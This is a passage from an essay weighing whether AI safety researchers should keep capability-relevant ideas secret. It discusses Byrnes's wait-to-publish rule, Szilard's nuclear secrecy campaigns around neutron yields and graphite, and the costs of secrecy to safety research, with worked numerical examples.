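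### Waiting for someone else to publish

Byrnes avoids some of these problems by holding back an idea until somebody else publishes it. He does this with ideas that people will have to discover before they can build human-level AI, and he calls silence about them a clear win. Once such an idea is public, he can openly do the safety work that depends on it.

The rule uses replaceability as a reason to hold back. Byrnes argues that if somebody else will make a discovery anyway, safety researchers will get to use it without his help. People usually use the same premise to argue that the discovery is harmless.

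Safety researchers lose time when an idea goes unpublished. Suppose others would publish the idea in three years and build dangerous AI two years after that, and the safety work based on it needs four years of effort by the whole field. If Byrnes publishes now, dangerous AI arrives in two years if the idea is the main thing holding AI back, but still in five if other obstacles remain.

| What he does now | Years of safety work if the idea is the main obstacle | Years of safety work if other obstacles remain |
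|---|---|---|
| Publishes | 2 | 5 |
| Says nothing and stops working on it | 2 | 2 |
| Says nothing and works on it privately, at half the field's pace | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the idea is the main obstacle, publishing doesn't help this work and leaves all other safety research with three fewer years, so Byrnes is clearly right in that case. Publishing is better when other obstacles remain, because it gives the field the four years it needs, and otherwise the field would start too late.

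Private work narrows the difference, but one person probably can't work at half the field's pace. At a tenth of the field's pace, three years of private work adds less than four months of the field's progress. Byrnes's rule therefore works best for ideas that would quickly bring dangerous AI closer, or whose safety applications won't take long to develop. Small research groups also lose less than individuals by following it, because they can do more before the idea becomes public.

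Another weakness of the rule is that it assumes whoever finds the idea next will publish it. That was reasonable when most leading researchers presented their results at conferences. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size, its design or how it was trained. If a company discovers the idea and keeps it secret, Byrnes may not learn that his wait is over until the company has built something with it, and he would then have less than two years, or none.

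He could reduce this risk by looking for signs that others had found the idea, such as a sudden improvement on the tasks it should help with. He could also share it with a few safety researchers at the companies most likely to discover it. They could get an early start on the work that depends on it, though any of them might tell a colleague.

### Szilard and the graphite secret

Physicists tried doing research without publishing it at the start of the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists in Germany split the uranium atom, he realised such a reaction might be possible. It would work only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others.

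Early in 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish experiments on the neutrons released by splitting uranium. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris had already reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons, didn't agree, and pointed out that some American results had reached the press. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about possible uses, including new explosives.

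One group's refusal was enough to end the attempt, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The Americans then published their own results, since they had little left to keep secret.

A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that very pure graphite would probably work. Szilard pressed for secrecy again, and this time the result stayed private. Later that year American scientists set up a committee, and journals could send it papers on uranium before deciding whether to print them.

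In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies later attacked.

Katja Grace's 2015 case study of Szilard examines the decision not to publish Fermi's graphite measurement. Its effect on the German bomb programme remains disputed. Publishing the measurement would have made Bothe's error obvious. But at least one German physicist suspected impurities, and officials seem to have thought that purifying enough graphite would cost more than using heavy water. Germany also never spent anything close to what the United States did. It may not have chosen graphite even if Fermi's measurement had been public.

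Withholding papers can also alert others to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on splitting uranium had stopped appearing in American and British journals. He guessed that the authors were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The physicists had several advantages that AI researchers lack. Only a few groups could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew each other. Many were refugees from fascism and feared the same enemy. They published in a handful of journals, whose editors could stop a paper. Governments soon took over the work and enforced secrecy by law. Even so, the physicists kept the graphite result private only after the failure of 1939 and the outbreak of war.

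Thousands of AI researchers can post a paper online without asking an editor. They change employers often and disagree about which company or country is the danger. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month. The chance of a leak within a month is then about 5% if five people know the secret and about 40% if 50 people do.

Some conditions for secrecy are more favourable in AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they already protect their methods from competitors. The many details of a large training run should also be easier to keep secret than a fact that fits into a sentence, such as that pure graphite works. But a rival could check the graphite claim only with a difficult measurement and unusually pure material, whereas someone who hears the main idea behind an improved training method can often test it on a small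 model in a few days.

Keeping the nuclear result secret also did not slow the American project. Fermi and Szilard used their graphite to build the first reactor in 1942, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb less than three years later. Secrecy may have helped one side win a race, but a safety researcher who wants more time for everyone also needs her own side not to use the result.

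### What secrecy costs safety

Outsiders can't correct mistakes they don't see. Late in his time at MIRI, Kwa's team discussed its work with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had known about them. The main one was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. An outsider could have told them this after a conversation, without learning any dangerous technical details.

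Bird Concept and colleagues report that Kwa would have preferred his team to work in public until it began to produce impressive results, and then go private. He doubted that the team would make a breakthrough all at once. Publishing at first would have exposed its early mistakes to criticism while it had little to keep secret. This is a good plan for research that advances gradually, but it works less well if the early public papers contain the insight that others need, as the work on induction heads did.

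Secrecy can also keep experts from settling their disagreements. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that MIRI's leaders think catastrophe is far more likely than equally experienced researchers such as Christiano and Shah do. They may disagree partly because they imagine different kinds of AI, some much easier to align than others. But people avoid describing in detail how human-level AI might work, for fear of helping someone build it. The essay argues that this silence badly hampers the discussion. If so, the precaution may leave researchers unsure which safety problems they need to solve.

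Researchers who don't know about each other's work will also repeat it. If five groups would each spend a year on the same flawed approach, and the first publishes its failure, the other four each save a year. Failed methods are usually safer to publish than successful ones, although a detailed account of why an approach failed may suggest a better one. MIRI publicly described the programme it abandoned only in broad terms, so outsiders can't easily tell which parts deserve another attempt.

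The universities that might check private work are also losing their role. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies and non-profits, which have more money and move faster, now do much of the safety research that universities might have done. But a company's safety team can't publish without its employer's permission, and the employer has reasons unrelated to safety for withholding a result.

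The biggest drawback of not publishing may be that a safety method never reaches the developer who needs it. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a method would halve that chance for any company that used it. Without the method, the total risk is about 9.6%. If all five use it, the risk falls to 4.9%. If the researcher shares it only with the two companies she trusts most, the risk falls to about 7.8%, which is roughly two fifths of the possible reduction. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since the companies she trusts are likely to be the ones that were already careful.

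Soares accepted in 2018 that MIRI's findings would have to reach the people building AI to do any good, and he described secrecy as a way to choose when to share them and with whom. Someone has to make that choice, so a researcher who withholds the honesty method should decide what would lead her to share it, such as a rival's release or evidence that models have begun to deceive their developers. She should also give a copy to someone who will share it if she doesn't.
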